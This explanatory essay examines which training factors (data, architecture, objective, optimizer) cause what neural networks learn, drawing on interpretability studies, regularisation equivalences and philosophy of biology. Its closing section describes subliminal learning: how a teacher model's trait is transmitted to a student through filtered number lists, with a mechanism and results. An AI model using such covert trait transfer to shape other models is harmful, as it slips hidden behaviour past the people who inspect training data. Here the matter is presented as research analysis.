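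At a width of 128, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as the attention rate rose. Wider networks switched at a higher attention rate, so the effect of attention depends on width. At a width of 1,024, one network learned the pizza algorithm even with normal attention, though this took several tries.

Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the rest out of the main comparison. Leaving them out could distort the measured effect of attention if attention also influences whether circles form. The researchers also kept the data, objective and optimizer settings fixed, so they couldn't test whether these affect which algorithm a network learns. Training length may matter, since one network with normal attention showed a pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded.

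### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like this, but each circle can still narrow the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on it. The correct answer stands out because it fits well on every circle.

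This pattern appeared in transformers and fully connected networks with up to four layers. Architecture still affected the number of circles. Fully connected networks with one hidden layer and fixed codes for the numbers used about p/2 circles, or 29 when p is 59. Adding a layer or letting the network learn its own codes greatly reduced that number.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further, arguing that networks with constant and normal attention also use equivalent intermediate representations. They trained 703 networks of each of four architectures. In both kinds of transformer, most neurons responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together on the circle, as expected from the pizza. Even a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock formed the disc of midpoints that the pizza uses.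 Fully connected networks that received the two codes side by side, instead of summed, formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which keeps the two angles separate.

The published clock network is strong evidence against a sharp division, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues overstate the similarity of the two kinds of transformer by calling them very close under all measures. On gradient symmetricity, their statistic for the distance between groups of networks is 0.78 for the two transformers, not much less than the 0.97 between transformers with normal attention and networks that simply add the two codes. On distance irrelevance, the transformers differ by only 0.21. Some neurons in the networks with normal attention also had a component that depended on the sum of the angles, so attention may do a little of the multiplication that the clock requires.

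The networks with normal attention also had three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight penalty of those with constant attention. These differences in settings could have created or hidden some of the difference between the two groups of networks.

### What counts as the same mechanism?

Suppose 90% of networks with normal attention learn the clock algorithm and all those with constant attention learn the pizza algorithm. Switching from constant to normal attention then raises the probability of learning the clock by 0.9. But if clock and pizza count as the same mechanism, every network learns it and the switch has no effect. Whether architecture is partly responsible for the mechanism therefore depends on how finely we distinguish mechanisms, even when everyone agrees about the weights.

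How much credit the optimizer deserves depends on whether we are explaining the algorithm or the number of neurons that carry it. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained fully connected networks to add modulo 31 using various learning rules. Some rules led only to memorization. Every rule that led to generalization produced the same circular algorithm, but the number of neurons that carried it varied widely. With the usual Adam optimizer, the effective number was about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. Giving every neuron a learning signal of the same size before Adam processed it raised the number to 254, with the same data and initial weights.

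The next table summarizes which choices made a difference at each level of description.

| What has to match for two mechanisms to count as the same | What made a difference |
|---|---|
| Abstract algorithm | none of the architectures compared |
| Disc or torus in the first layer | whether the network adds the two codes or places them side by side |
| Distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity | attention and width |
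| Number of circles | depth and learned codes, in fully connected networks |
| Number of neurons in use | optimizer |

How much responsibility we assign to data can also depend on how we describe the algorithm. Networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime seemed to use a different and messier algorithm than networks trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they seemed different because multiplication was analysed with a tool suited to addition. The network turns multiplication into addition by treating numbers as powers of the same base. Modulo 5, for example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so their product is 2⁵, which equals 2. At this level of description, changing the data from sums to products does not change the algorithm.

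A finer description of a network's algorithm can predict behavior that a coarser one misses. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of a pizza network's circles, it failed on pairs of numbers with particular differences, whereas a clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. Sager and colleagues found that networks using more neurons were more robust to having some deleted, while those using fewer adapted to subtraction about twice as fast. Someone who only wants to know whether a network will add correctly can ignore both distinctions.

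### What factorial training could settle

These tasks are small enough for full factorial experiments. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 2,812 networks for their main comparison. Testing two settings of each of the four factors requires 16 configurations, so the same number of networks would allow about 175 seeds per configuration, enough to detect fairly modest interactions.

Such an experiment could show whether the point at which networks switch from pizza to clock shifts with the weight penalty or the amount of training data. Scoring every network, including those without circles, on all the measures would show how much of the dispute comes from different training settings and how much from different definitions. For in-context learning, researchers could run the missing recurrent condition and follow both architectures for 50 million steps. The results would give a separate norm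 of reaction for each definition of the mechanism, but they wouldn't determine which definition researchers should use.

The answers might not carry over to large models. Chan and colleagues' 12-layer transformer had about 830,000 weights, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as Llama-3.1-8B, which learned arithmetic along with everything else in its training text. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B reuses its base-10 addition mechanism to work with months, weekdays and hours. A network trained only on sums modulo 59 has no general addition mechanism to reuse, so experiments on it can't show which factors lead to reuse.

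The fading of in-context learning may also be hard to observe in large models. Singh and colleagues replaced the handwritten characters with word representations from LLaMA language models, and the ability still faded whenever it had emerged. But ordinary text contains far more distinct items than their datasets, and more classes slowed the fading in their experiments. A large language model might therefore finish training long before it lost the ability.

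## Can one factor do the work of another?

Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning faded during long training, and that a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent this. Stopping training earlier would also have preserved in-context learning. Changing the objective can therefore have much the same effect as changing an optimizer setting, as in the either-suffices table. In a few simple cases, we can prove that changes to different factors constrain the weights in the same way, steering training away from the same solutions.

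### Adding noise to the data

Linear regression predicts a number y from a list of inputs x by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. We write this sum as w·x, so the squared loss on one example is (y − w·x)².

Suppose that each time an example comes up, the program adds fresh random noise ε to its inputs. The noise on each input is independent, with mean zero and variance s². The loss is now

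(y − w·x − w·ε)² = (y − w·x)² − 2(y − w·x)(w·ε) + (w·ε)²

The middle term averages to zero because the noise does. The last term averages to s² times the sum of the squared weights, because the noise on one input is unrelated to the noise on another. So the expected loss is

E[(y − w·(x + ε))²] = (y − w·x)² + s²‖w‖²

With weights of 3 and 4 and s = 0.5, the noise adds 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 to the loss on every example. A team could instead train on the original data, add s²‖w‖² to the objective and get the same best weights. Statisticians call the penalized version ridge regression, and *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) describes the correspondence as well known and exact for linear regression. The penalty has to leave out any constant term in the model, because the noise doesn't affect it.

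The two versions match only on average. A training run draws a limited number of noise values, so its individual steps differ from those the penalty would produce.

Bishop (1995) derived an approximation for neural networks in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. Small input noise ε changes the network's output f(x) by about ε·∇f(x), where ∇f(x) measures how sensitive the output is to each input. By the same steps as before, the noise adds about s²‖∇f(x)‖² to the expected loss. In a linear model ∇f(x) is just w, which gives the earlier result.

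If f is curved, there is another term, proportional to f(x) − y. Bishop showed that this term becomes negligible at the minimum if the noise is small, the dataset is large and the network is flexible enough to predict the average target for each input. The errors above and below that average then cancel.

In a nonlinear network, noise discourages sensitivity to the input rather than large weights as such. A network with large weights may hardly respond to a small change in its input if its units' outputs have levelled off.

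Bishop also gave a third method, training with neither noise nor a penalty and then calculating a small correction to the finished weights. For small noise, this gives the same result as training with noise or with a penalty, although it doesn't change any of the four factors during training.

One change to the data can also have the same effect as changes to two other factors together. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) analyses a limiting case in which adding noise is equivalent to using a different activation function, which is part of the architecture, and a weighted penalty on the squared weights, which is part of the objective.

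### Stopping early

In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, Bishop (1995) compared noise and penalties with early stopping, which means ending training before the network fits the training data as closely as it can. He assumed that the loss is shaped like a bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others. Let h be the curvature in one direction, and suppose that the weights start at zero. After T steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, the weight in that direction has covered this fraction of the distance to the bottom of the bowl:

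1 − (1 − ηh)ᵀ

If we instead add the penalty (λ′/2)‖w‖² and train to the end, the fraction is

h / (h + λ′)

Bishop pointed out that 1/(ηT) plays roughly the role of λ′. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, for example, the matching penalty is 0.1:

| Curvature | Fraction covered after 100 steps | Fraction covered with λ′ = 0.1 | λ′ that would match early stopping exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
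| 1 | over 99.9% | 91% | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 50% | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 0.095 |

Both methods keep weights near zero in the shallow directions, where the data provide little information about the best value. But the last column shows that no single penalty reproduces early stopping. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that, on this kind of problem, the weights after each step of gradient descent exactly minimize the loss plus some penalty. The penalty's strength differs between directions, and the data determine how.

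They also showed that the practical difference is limited. They measured the error of early stopping and ridge regression as the expected squared distance between the estimated and true weights. With infinitely small steps and the matching penalty, the error of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. If each method uses its best setting and the errors are averaged over the possible true weights, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22.

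These guarantees apply to linear models. In a deep network the curvature changes during training, and Bishop noted that the result of early stopping depends on the random initial weights and the path training takes from them. Transformers whose training was stopped early failed to learn the hierarchical rule of grammar, but we can't infer from these proofs that a weight penalty would have had the same effect.

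### Weight decay under different optimizers

With plain SGD, weight decay of strength λ is exactly equivalent to a penalty with λ′ = λ/η, but even this equivalence can change how we divide the credit. Suppose a network's accuracy is 90% when λ is 0.0001 and 80% otherwise. A team that varies the learning rate and the penalty gets these results:

| | λ′ = 0.001 | λ′ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
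| η = 0.01 | 80% | 90% |

Another team varies the learning rate and the decay:

| | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| η = 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| η = 0.01 | 90% | 80% |

All the variance comes from the interaction in the first table and from weight decay in the second, although both teams are studying the same kind of training and differ only in the names they chose for its settings.

Loshchilov and Hutter found a similar pattern in real networks. When they used a penalty with SGD, the best combinations of learning rate and penalty lay along a diagonal, so changing just one of them could make the results worse. When they applied the decay outside the loss, they could choose the two settings more independently. (Their SGD used momentum, so the two versions weren't exactly equivalent.)

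With Adam, weight decay and an L2 penalty differ because Adam divides the penalty's gradient by a running estimate of each weight's usual gradient size. If that size is 10 for one weight and 0.1 for another, the penalty shrinks the first weight at a hundredth of the rate of the second.

Loshchilov and Hutter showed that if Adam's estimates of gradient size never changed, some penalty in the objective would be equivalent to weight decay. It would have to multiply each squared weight by the usual size of that weight's gradient. But Adam updates its estimates at every step, so the penalty would also have to change at every step, in a way that depends on the data the network has already seen. The objective can therefore replace weight decay under one optimizer but not under another.

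It is less clear why AdamW usually works better than Adam with a penalty. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) suggests that applying weight decay outside the loss makes the weight vectors in different parts of a network turn at similar rates during training, whereas a penalty in the loss makes some turn faster than others.

### Rotated images or a built-in symmetry

A network is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the corresponding way. For example, if it predicts where a falling object will land, rotating the whole scene should rotate the prediction. When the output is a label, rotating the input should leave the label unchanged. Engineers can build this property into the architecture or train an ordinary network on rotated copies of the data.

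In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved that the second approach can work perfectly in an idealized case. If many infinitely wide networks start from different random weights and train on every rotated copy of every example, their average prediction is exactly equivariant throughout training, even for inputs unlike any in the training data.

The proof uses the fact that such an average makes predictions by comparing a new input with each training example. For a simple fully connected network, rotating both inputs in the same way doesn't change the result of the comparison. Rotating only the new input therefore has the same effect as rotating all the training examples the other way. Since the training set already contains every rotation, this only reorders the examples, and the prediction stays the same.

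Individual networks' predictions can change a lot when the input is rotated, even if their average barely changes. Gerken and Kessel trained fully connected networks to predict the energy of a 5 × 5 grid of magnetic spins, an energy that stays the same when the grid is rotated by 90 degrees. On unfamiliar grids, a single network's predictions varied between rotations by about 82% of a typical energy, while the average prediction of many wide networks varied by 0.8%.

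They also trained networks on pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits. The next table gives the average number of orientations for which the answer was the same as for the upright image.

| Method | 4 orientations | 8 orientations | 16 orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated training images, no averaging | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Rotated training images, average of 100 networks | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
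| Rotation built into the architecture | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |

The built-in symmetry is imperfect with more than four orientations, because turning a square grid of pixels by less than 90 degrees requires estimating new pixel values. The test measures only whether the network gives a digit the same label at every angle, since a network trained on clothing can't label digits correctly.

*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the proof to networks of finite width trained by SGD with random rotations. The extended proof requires the architecture to satisfy a symmetry condition and the distribution of initial weights to favour no orientation. The data can therefore supply the symmetry only if the architecture and initialization are compatible with it. The paper describes its experiments as supportive but not conclusive.

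Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) asked in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* whether building a symmetry into a network still helps when data and computing power are plentiful. They trained two kinds of transformer to predict how rigid objects move and collide in a simulation, a standard one and one with built-in symmetry under rotation, translation and reflection.

The built-in symmetry reduced the amount of data the network needed. The standard transformer could largely make up the difference by training on randomly transformed copies of the data, if it passed through the dataset enough times. But with practically unlimited data, the symmetric transformer still had a lower error at every computing budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and its advantage didn't shrink as the budget grew.

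This result depends on how one measures computing power. Brehmer and colleagues counted the operations a network needs in theory, but of two networks with the same count, one could take up to ten times as long to train as the other. Their program for the symmetric transformer used the hardware less efficiently, so a team that cares about training time today might reach a different conclusion. They also acknowledge that two prominent projects, one on protein folding and one on the shapes of molecules, found no benefit from equivariant architectures and used augmentation instead.

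The standard transformer also did not have to learn every regularity from the data, because both networks treated the surfaces of the objects as an unordered set and could move objects only as rigid bodies. The experiment therefore compares two ways of supplying one symmetry when the architecture already supplies others.

For image models, *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that model size, the amount of data or the training recipe can affect learned equivariance more than the architecture does. Equivariance was worse on test images than on training images in every model class it examined. Even architectures designed to be equivariant lose some equivariance in the simple nonlinear functions between layers. So neither building in a symmetry nor learning it on the training data guarantees that it will hold on new data.

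### Replacing the noise of small batches

SGD estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so every step contains some random error. Many researchers believed neural networks needed this noise to perform well on new data. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this belief in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* by training a ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at every step. Each row below the second keeps the setup of the row above it and adds another change.

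| Training | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|
| Batches of 128 images, 117,000 steps | 95.70% |
| All images at once, 300 steps | 75.42% |
| 3,000 steps and a gentler learning-rate schedule | 87.36% |
| Limit on the length of the gradient | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 95.54% |
| Gradient penalty calculated on groups of 32 images instead of 128 | 95.68% |

The penalty came from earlier theoretical work, which had found that small batches have approximately the same effect as adding this term to the loss:

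(η/4) × average over groups B of ‖∇L_B(w)‖²

Here L_B is the loss on one small group of images. The penalty is low only when the gradient is small for each group separately, so it isn't enough for the gradients of different groups to cancel out. The penalty is part of the objective, but its strength depends on the learning rate, which is part of the optimizer.

Geiping and colleagues say that explicit regularization can completely replace the implicit regularization of SGD. The final accuracy supports this, but the penalty contributed only a small part of the gain. Longer training, the new schedule and the limit on the gradient, all optimizer settings, contributed 18.4 of the 20.3 points. Small batches had mostly been helping the network to train properly.

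Even the remaining gain doesn't belong to the penalty alone, as the accuracies without the penalty and with it (on groups of 128) show:

| | Original learning rate | Doubled learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.85% | 93.75% |
| Penalty | 94.70% | 95.54% |

Doubling the learning rate slightly lowers accuracy without the penalty but raises it by 0.84 points with the penalty. The penalty adds 0.85 points at the original learning rate and 1.79 points at the doubled rate.

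Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD raised accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs. We would expect this if small batches already supplied the same constraint. However, the experiment didn't remove small batches entirely. The penalty still used fixed groups of images, as did batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals using averages over a group.

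The runs in the tables also used random flips and crops, so Geiping and colleagues removed this source of noise by using a fixed set of ten altered copies of each image instead. Full-batch training, which uses the entire set at each step and here had no randomness after initialization, reached 95.11% in a single run, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same copies. Without any altered copies, full-batch training reached 89.17% and well-tuned SGD 90.07%. The altered copies raised the full-batch result by about 6 points without adding noise to training.

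This is good evidence that noise isn't necessary for high accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same approach worked for several other convolutional networks, though VGG-16 needed a different limit on the gradient and was slightly less accurate than with SGD. Geiping and colleagues also found that the loss was similarly flat around the solutions of SGD and their final method, but we can't tell from this or from the similar accuracy whether the two networks recognize objects in the same way.

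### Equal answers from different procedures

Suppose two networks recognize a cup in any of four orientations and give the same answer for every picture of a cup. The first applies the same filters at all four orientations because its designers built in the symmetry. The second learned a separate set of filters for each orientation from rotated photographs.

If we deleted the filters that the second network uses for upside-down cups, it would still recognize upright ones. The first network has no separate filters for upside-down cups. If we trained both networks to recognize a teapot using only upright photographs, the first would also recognize it upside down, but the second might not, because nothing in its architecture links what it learns about one orientation to the others.

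In this example, the data and the architecture constrain answers about cups in the same way, but they produce different mechanisms. In the linear regression example, noise and the penalty lead to the same weights, so the finished models are identical. How fully one factor can replace another depends on whether we need to match the model's answers, its mechanism or its weights.

### Crediting the constraint instead of the factor

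If several factors can impose the same constraint, we could credit the constraint rather than any one factor. Geiping and colleagues come close to this when they call the noise from small batches "an intermediate factor" and suggest that its effects on training are what matter.

This proposal handles substitutes well. In the either-suffices table, D1 and A1 each make the network treat all positions alike. Replacing only one of them changes nothing, so removing one component at a time would miss both. But the mechanism would disappear if we prevented the network from treating all positions alike. The mechanism depends on that constraint but not on which factor imposes it, just as Moriarty's death depended on someone shooting him but not on whether it was Holmes or Watson.

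A mechanism shared by two factors can also explain results that would seem unrelated if the factors were only listed. Someone who knows that input noise with variance s² in linear regression adds s²‖w‖² to the expected squared error can predict the effect of the equivalent weight penalty without training another model.

One objection is that, for any finished network, we could define a penalty that is zero at its final weights and enormous everywhere else. Training with that penalty would lead to the same network, but it would be absurd to credit the penalty with producing the original. Ali and colleagues' result is much more informative because it gives a general formula for the penalty in each direction. But they derived that penalty from the behaviour of gradient descent, and it was not part of the objective used in training.

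To avoid this problem, researchers would have to define the constraint without referring to the mechanism it should explain, and measure it separately. For example, they could train three groups of networks, one with input noise, one with a weight penalty and one with early stopping, and choose the settings so that all three groups have the same average sensitivity to their inputs. If 80% of the networks in each group develop the mechanism, that supports crediting low sensitivity. If the figures are 80%, 80% and 20%, early stopping must have some other effect as well. Even equal figures wouldn't be conclusive, because the three methods might share another effect that the researchers didn't measure.

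A constraint also has its own causes, and attributing a result to the constraint doesn't show how much each cause contributed. In the extended version of Gerken and Kessel's proof, the ensemble's symmetry comes from the rotated data together with a suitable architecture and suitable initial weights. A team that wants its next model to lack the symmetry has to change the data, the architecture or the initialization, and check that the remaining factors don't produce the symmetry anyway.

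## Is training data a more important cause than the other factors?

A popular view is that a team should change the data if it wants its next model to learn something different. James Betker, who had trained many generative models during nearly a year at OpenAI, argued for a strong version of this view in a blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023). He wrote that large enough models trained for long enough on the same dataset converge to the same point. He reported that image generators built from convolutional networks produced the same images as those built from vision transformers. He also reported that autoregressive generators, which produce a picture piece by piece, produced the same images as diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it. Betker concluded that the dataset, rather than the architecture, hyperparameters or optimizer, determines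 a model's behaviour, and that a name like "ChatGPT" or "Claude" therefore refers to a dataset rather than a set of weights.

Betker published no measurements, but there is a good argument for something like his conclusion. Let q(y | x) be how often y follows x in the source of the data, and p(y | x) the probability that the network gives to y. The average cross-entropy loss at x is

−Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x)

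where the sum runs over every possible y. It is lowest when p equals q. Every network that is flexible enough and reaches the minimum therefore gives the same probabilities, at least for inputs that the data cover.

But the argument depends on the objective. Suppose half the cats in a collection of photographs are black and half are white, and a network has to draw a cat in a fixed pose. If the objective is to minimize the squared error of each pixel, the best drawing is a grey cat, so the network no longer imitates the dataset even though the dataset is the same.

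### Evidence from language models

The best evidence for Betker's view comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They trained language models on different collections of text and compared each model's loss on ordinary text with its loss on test questions as training went on. Changing the text moved a model onto a clearly different curve. Changing the architecture, size, learning rate or weight decay hardly moved it. They compared Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which instead carries a running summary of the text. These are the average losses on five tests for models with about 420 million weights, after about 8 billion tokens:

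| Training text | Mamba | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

If the six cells count equally, the data account for 98% of the variance. Much of this comes from one test, MMLU, on which the models trained on FineWeb-Edu did far better than the others. Without MMLU, the data still account for 89%.

This is strong evidence that the text mattered more than the choice between these two architectures. The evidence about optimizers is much weaker, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues left out the runs with plain Adam, which generally failed to converge, and the remaining runs all used AdamW. Comparing models at the same loss on ordinary text also ignores how much computing power each needed to reach that loss. Some published models fell off the expected curves, possibly because they used the same weights to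 read tokens in and to predict them. The researchers did not test whether Llama and Mamba reach their similar losses by similar internal procedures.

Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* links each milestone in the field to the first large-scale use of a new source of data, such as ImageNet or the web. But new methods and new data often arrived together, so this pattern doesn't show that the methods mattered less.

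### Causal parity

Betker treats data much as many biologists treat DNA. They see DNA as carrying the information for building an organism, and the rest of the cell as machinery that reads it. Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray reject this view and defend causal parity, the thesis that when several causes are jointly necessary, none is privileged in principle. Making a protein requires enzymes and raw materials as well as a gene, so being necessary can't make the gene special.

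The same reasoning applies to training, which needs all four factors. Causal parity doesn't imply that they all play the same role. As Marcel Weber explains in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, anyone who gives one cause a special role has to say what that role is. Philosophers of biology have proposed two main answers for DNA, and both could be applied to data.

### Actual difference makers

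Kenneth Waters proposed in 2007 that biologists single out actual difference makers. A cause is an actual difference maker in a population if it varies there and its variation explains the variation in the effect. If the cells in a sample have the same enzymes but different DNA, the DNA can explain why they make different proteins, but the enzymes can't.

By this standard, data are the actual difference maker among Qin and colleagues' networks, because the researchers changed only the statements that a transformer had to copy. Architecture is the actual difference maker among McCoy and colleagues' tree and sequential networks, which learned from the same sentences. If nearly all commercial chatbots are transformers trained in much the same way, data would explain many of the differences among them.

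On Waters's answer, therefore, data is a more important cause only within a given collection of models. Lewontin would have accepted this as a claim about differences between those models, but denied that anything about causes in general follows from it.

### Causal specificity

In 2010 James Woodward offered an answer that depends less on a particular population. He observed that some causes control their effects more finely than others. A dimmer can set a lamp to many levels of brightness, while a switch only turns it on or off. Causal specificity is the extent to which different settings of a cause produce different outcomes. It is greatest when there are many settings and each produces a different outcome.

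Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned this idea into a formula:

I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ)

The formula measures how much, on average, setting the cause C reduces our uncertainty about the effect E. The hat means that someone sets C by intervening. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is 3 bits for eight equally likely outcomes and 1 bit for two.

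Suppose a team can train on any of eight corpora, all equally likely, and each makes the network learn a different rule. Knowing the corpus reduces our uncertainty about the rule from 3 bits to zero, so the specificity of the data is 3 bits. Suppose the team can also use either of two optimizers, one that works and one that prevents the network from learning any rule. The choice of optimizer can carry at most 1 bit, because there are only two options.

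These values change with the probabilities. If a fraction r of the runs use the working optimizer, the data carry r times the entropy of the corpora, and the optimizer carries −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r) bits.

| Corpora | Runs with the working optimizer | Data | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 100% | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Equally likely | 90% | 2.70 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Equally likely | 50% | 1.50 bits | 1 bit |
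| Equally likely | 10% | 0.30 bits | 0.47 bits |
| One used in 90% of runs, the other seven equally in the rest | 50% | 0.37 bits | 1 bit |

In the last two rows, the optimizer is more specific than the data, though it never affects which rule a network learns. Griffiths and colleagues make the general point that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the settings of the cause.

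Biologists would call a cause like this optimizer permissive, meaning that it merely triggers or allows a complex process. They call a cause instructive if it shapes the result. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) used measures of this kind to make the distinction precise. A reply, *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (2019), argues that we need a second information measure alongside this one. The fourth row of the table suggests why, since a permissive cause there carries more bits than an instructive one.

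### Which alternatives should count?

Griffiths and colleagues used the measure to check whether DNA is more specific than other causes. Their most striking case is *DSCAM*, a fruit-fly gene active mainly in nerve cells. Before a cell makes a protein, it cuts up a copy of the gene and joins some of the pieces, a process called splicing. Splicing can produce 38,016 proteins from this gene. If all are equally likely, splicing carries log₂ 38,016, or about 15.2 bits. The cells of one fly's brain all have the same DNA, so the DNA carries 0 bits.

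Weber objects to counting only the variation that exists in some population, because the result then depends heavily on how common each variant is. Counting everything physically possible is no better, because it would include a cell whose genetic code changed after every step in building a protein. He proposes counting variants that could arise naturally with reasonable probability and would leave the rest of the organism working. Mutations in DNA meet this test. Changing the splicing enzymes usually doesn't produce new proteins from the same gene, because the enzymes would no longer recognize where to cut. Weber concludes that DNA has relevant variation beyond what we observe and that the splicing machinery does not.

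Teams can train a language model on text about almost anything, in any style or language, and still expect training to work. They usually choose from a few families of architecture and a few optimizers, because many other choices would make training fail. If we count only the alternatives a team could realistically use, data are probably the most specific cause of what a language model knows.

The same standard has to apply to every factor. If we allow any possible corpus, including text written to teach one peculiar rule, we should also allow any possible architecture, including one with that rule written into its program. Architecture could then determine what the network learns as specifically as data does. The advantage of data therefore depends on what engineers can easily vary, which is a good reason for them to spend time on data but doesn't show that data is a more important cause.

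### Many functions fit the same data

Training data can be a very specific cause of what a network learns and still leave open how it generalises. Suppose a network must reply yes or no to each of the 1,024 possible lists of ten yes-or-no answers. If a fair coin flip decides each correct reply, it takes 1,024 bits to specify the complete function. A dataset that covers 1,000 of the inputs supplies 1,000 of those bits, but 2²⁴ functions, about 16.8 million, fit it perfectly. They differ only on the other 24 inputs, which are the only ones a test of generalisation uses.

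When several functions fit the training data, which one a network learns also depends on its inductive bias. In McCoy and colleagues' grammar experiments, a tree network and a comparable sequential network learned from the same ambiguous questions, but only the tree network followed the hierarchical rule.

Specificity can also miss a cause that affects every outcome. Suppose there are eight corpora and eight rules. With architecture A0, each corpus teaches the rule with the same number. With A1, each corpus teaches the next rule, and corpus 8 teaches rule 1. Changing the architecture while keeping the corpus fixed always changes the rule. But if all sixteen combinations are equally likely, the architecture alone provides 0 bits of information about the rule, while the corpus alone provides 2. The architecture provides the third bit, needed to identify the rule, only when the corpus is already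 known. As with variance shares, reporting one number for each factor hides this interaction.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which the same data have different effects on different models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and then have it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but properly formatted numbers, train a second model, the student, on the rest, and ask it to name its favourite animal. Students often say "cat", though the data from the teacher contain no text about cats. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and found it when teacher and student came from the same base model (the already trained network from which each starts) but not when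 they came from different ones.

According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Cloud and colleagues explained this by the weights that the two models share at the start. A simple calculation gives the idea. Let the base model have weights w₀ and the teacher w₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave it the trait. Let J be the matrix that says how much each output changes when each weight does. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about Jδ. If a student starts at w₀ and takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights move by about

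η JᵀJδ

The component of this movement along δ is proportional to ‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher's weights, or at worst sideways, even if the input has nothing to do with cats. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same pattern for a skill. The teacher was a Qwen model that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy. Students learned from its answers to unrelated instructions, while control students learned from an ordinary model's answers.

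| Student's base model | Answers from an ordinary model | Answers from the letter-counting teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same as the teacher | 26.6% | about 44% |
| Nemotron, different from the teacher | 9.3% | 9.5% |

The teacher's answers raised one student's accuracy by about 17 points and barely raised the other's, much as in the table where both factors are needed.

Tang and colleagues' experiments count against one reply that someone who agrees with Betker could make, that base models differ mainly because of their own training data. The experiments used small Pythia models that shared a training corpus and architecture, and compared each student with controls trained on an untuned model's numbers. The second column below gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did, and the third gives the median rise in the probability of naming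 the animal among those students.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The base models in the last three rows differed essentially only in their seeds, which belong to none of the four factors. The seed strongly influenced what a student learned from the teacher's numbers.

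The table also shows that subliminal learning doesn't strictly require shared initial weights, although *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that it does. When students instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for text the students had written, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base model. The base model's importance may therefore depend on the objective, although the two experiments also differed in how the teachers acquired their preferences.

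Optimizer settings matter too. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, whose complexity is limited by a number called the rank. With a teacher model that favoured wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training, and afterwards in 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA. That conclusion seems too strong, because Tang and colleagues later produced the effect in a Pythia model by training all its weights with plain SGD.

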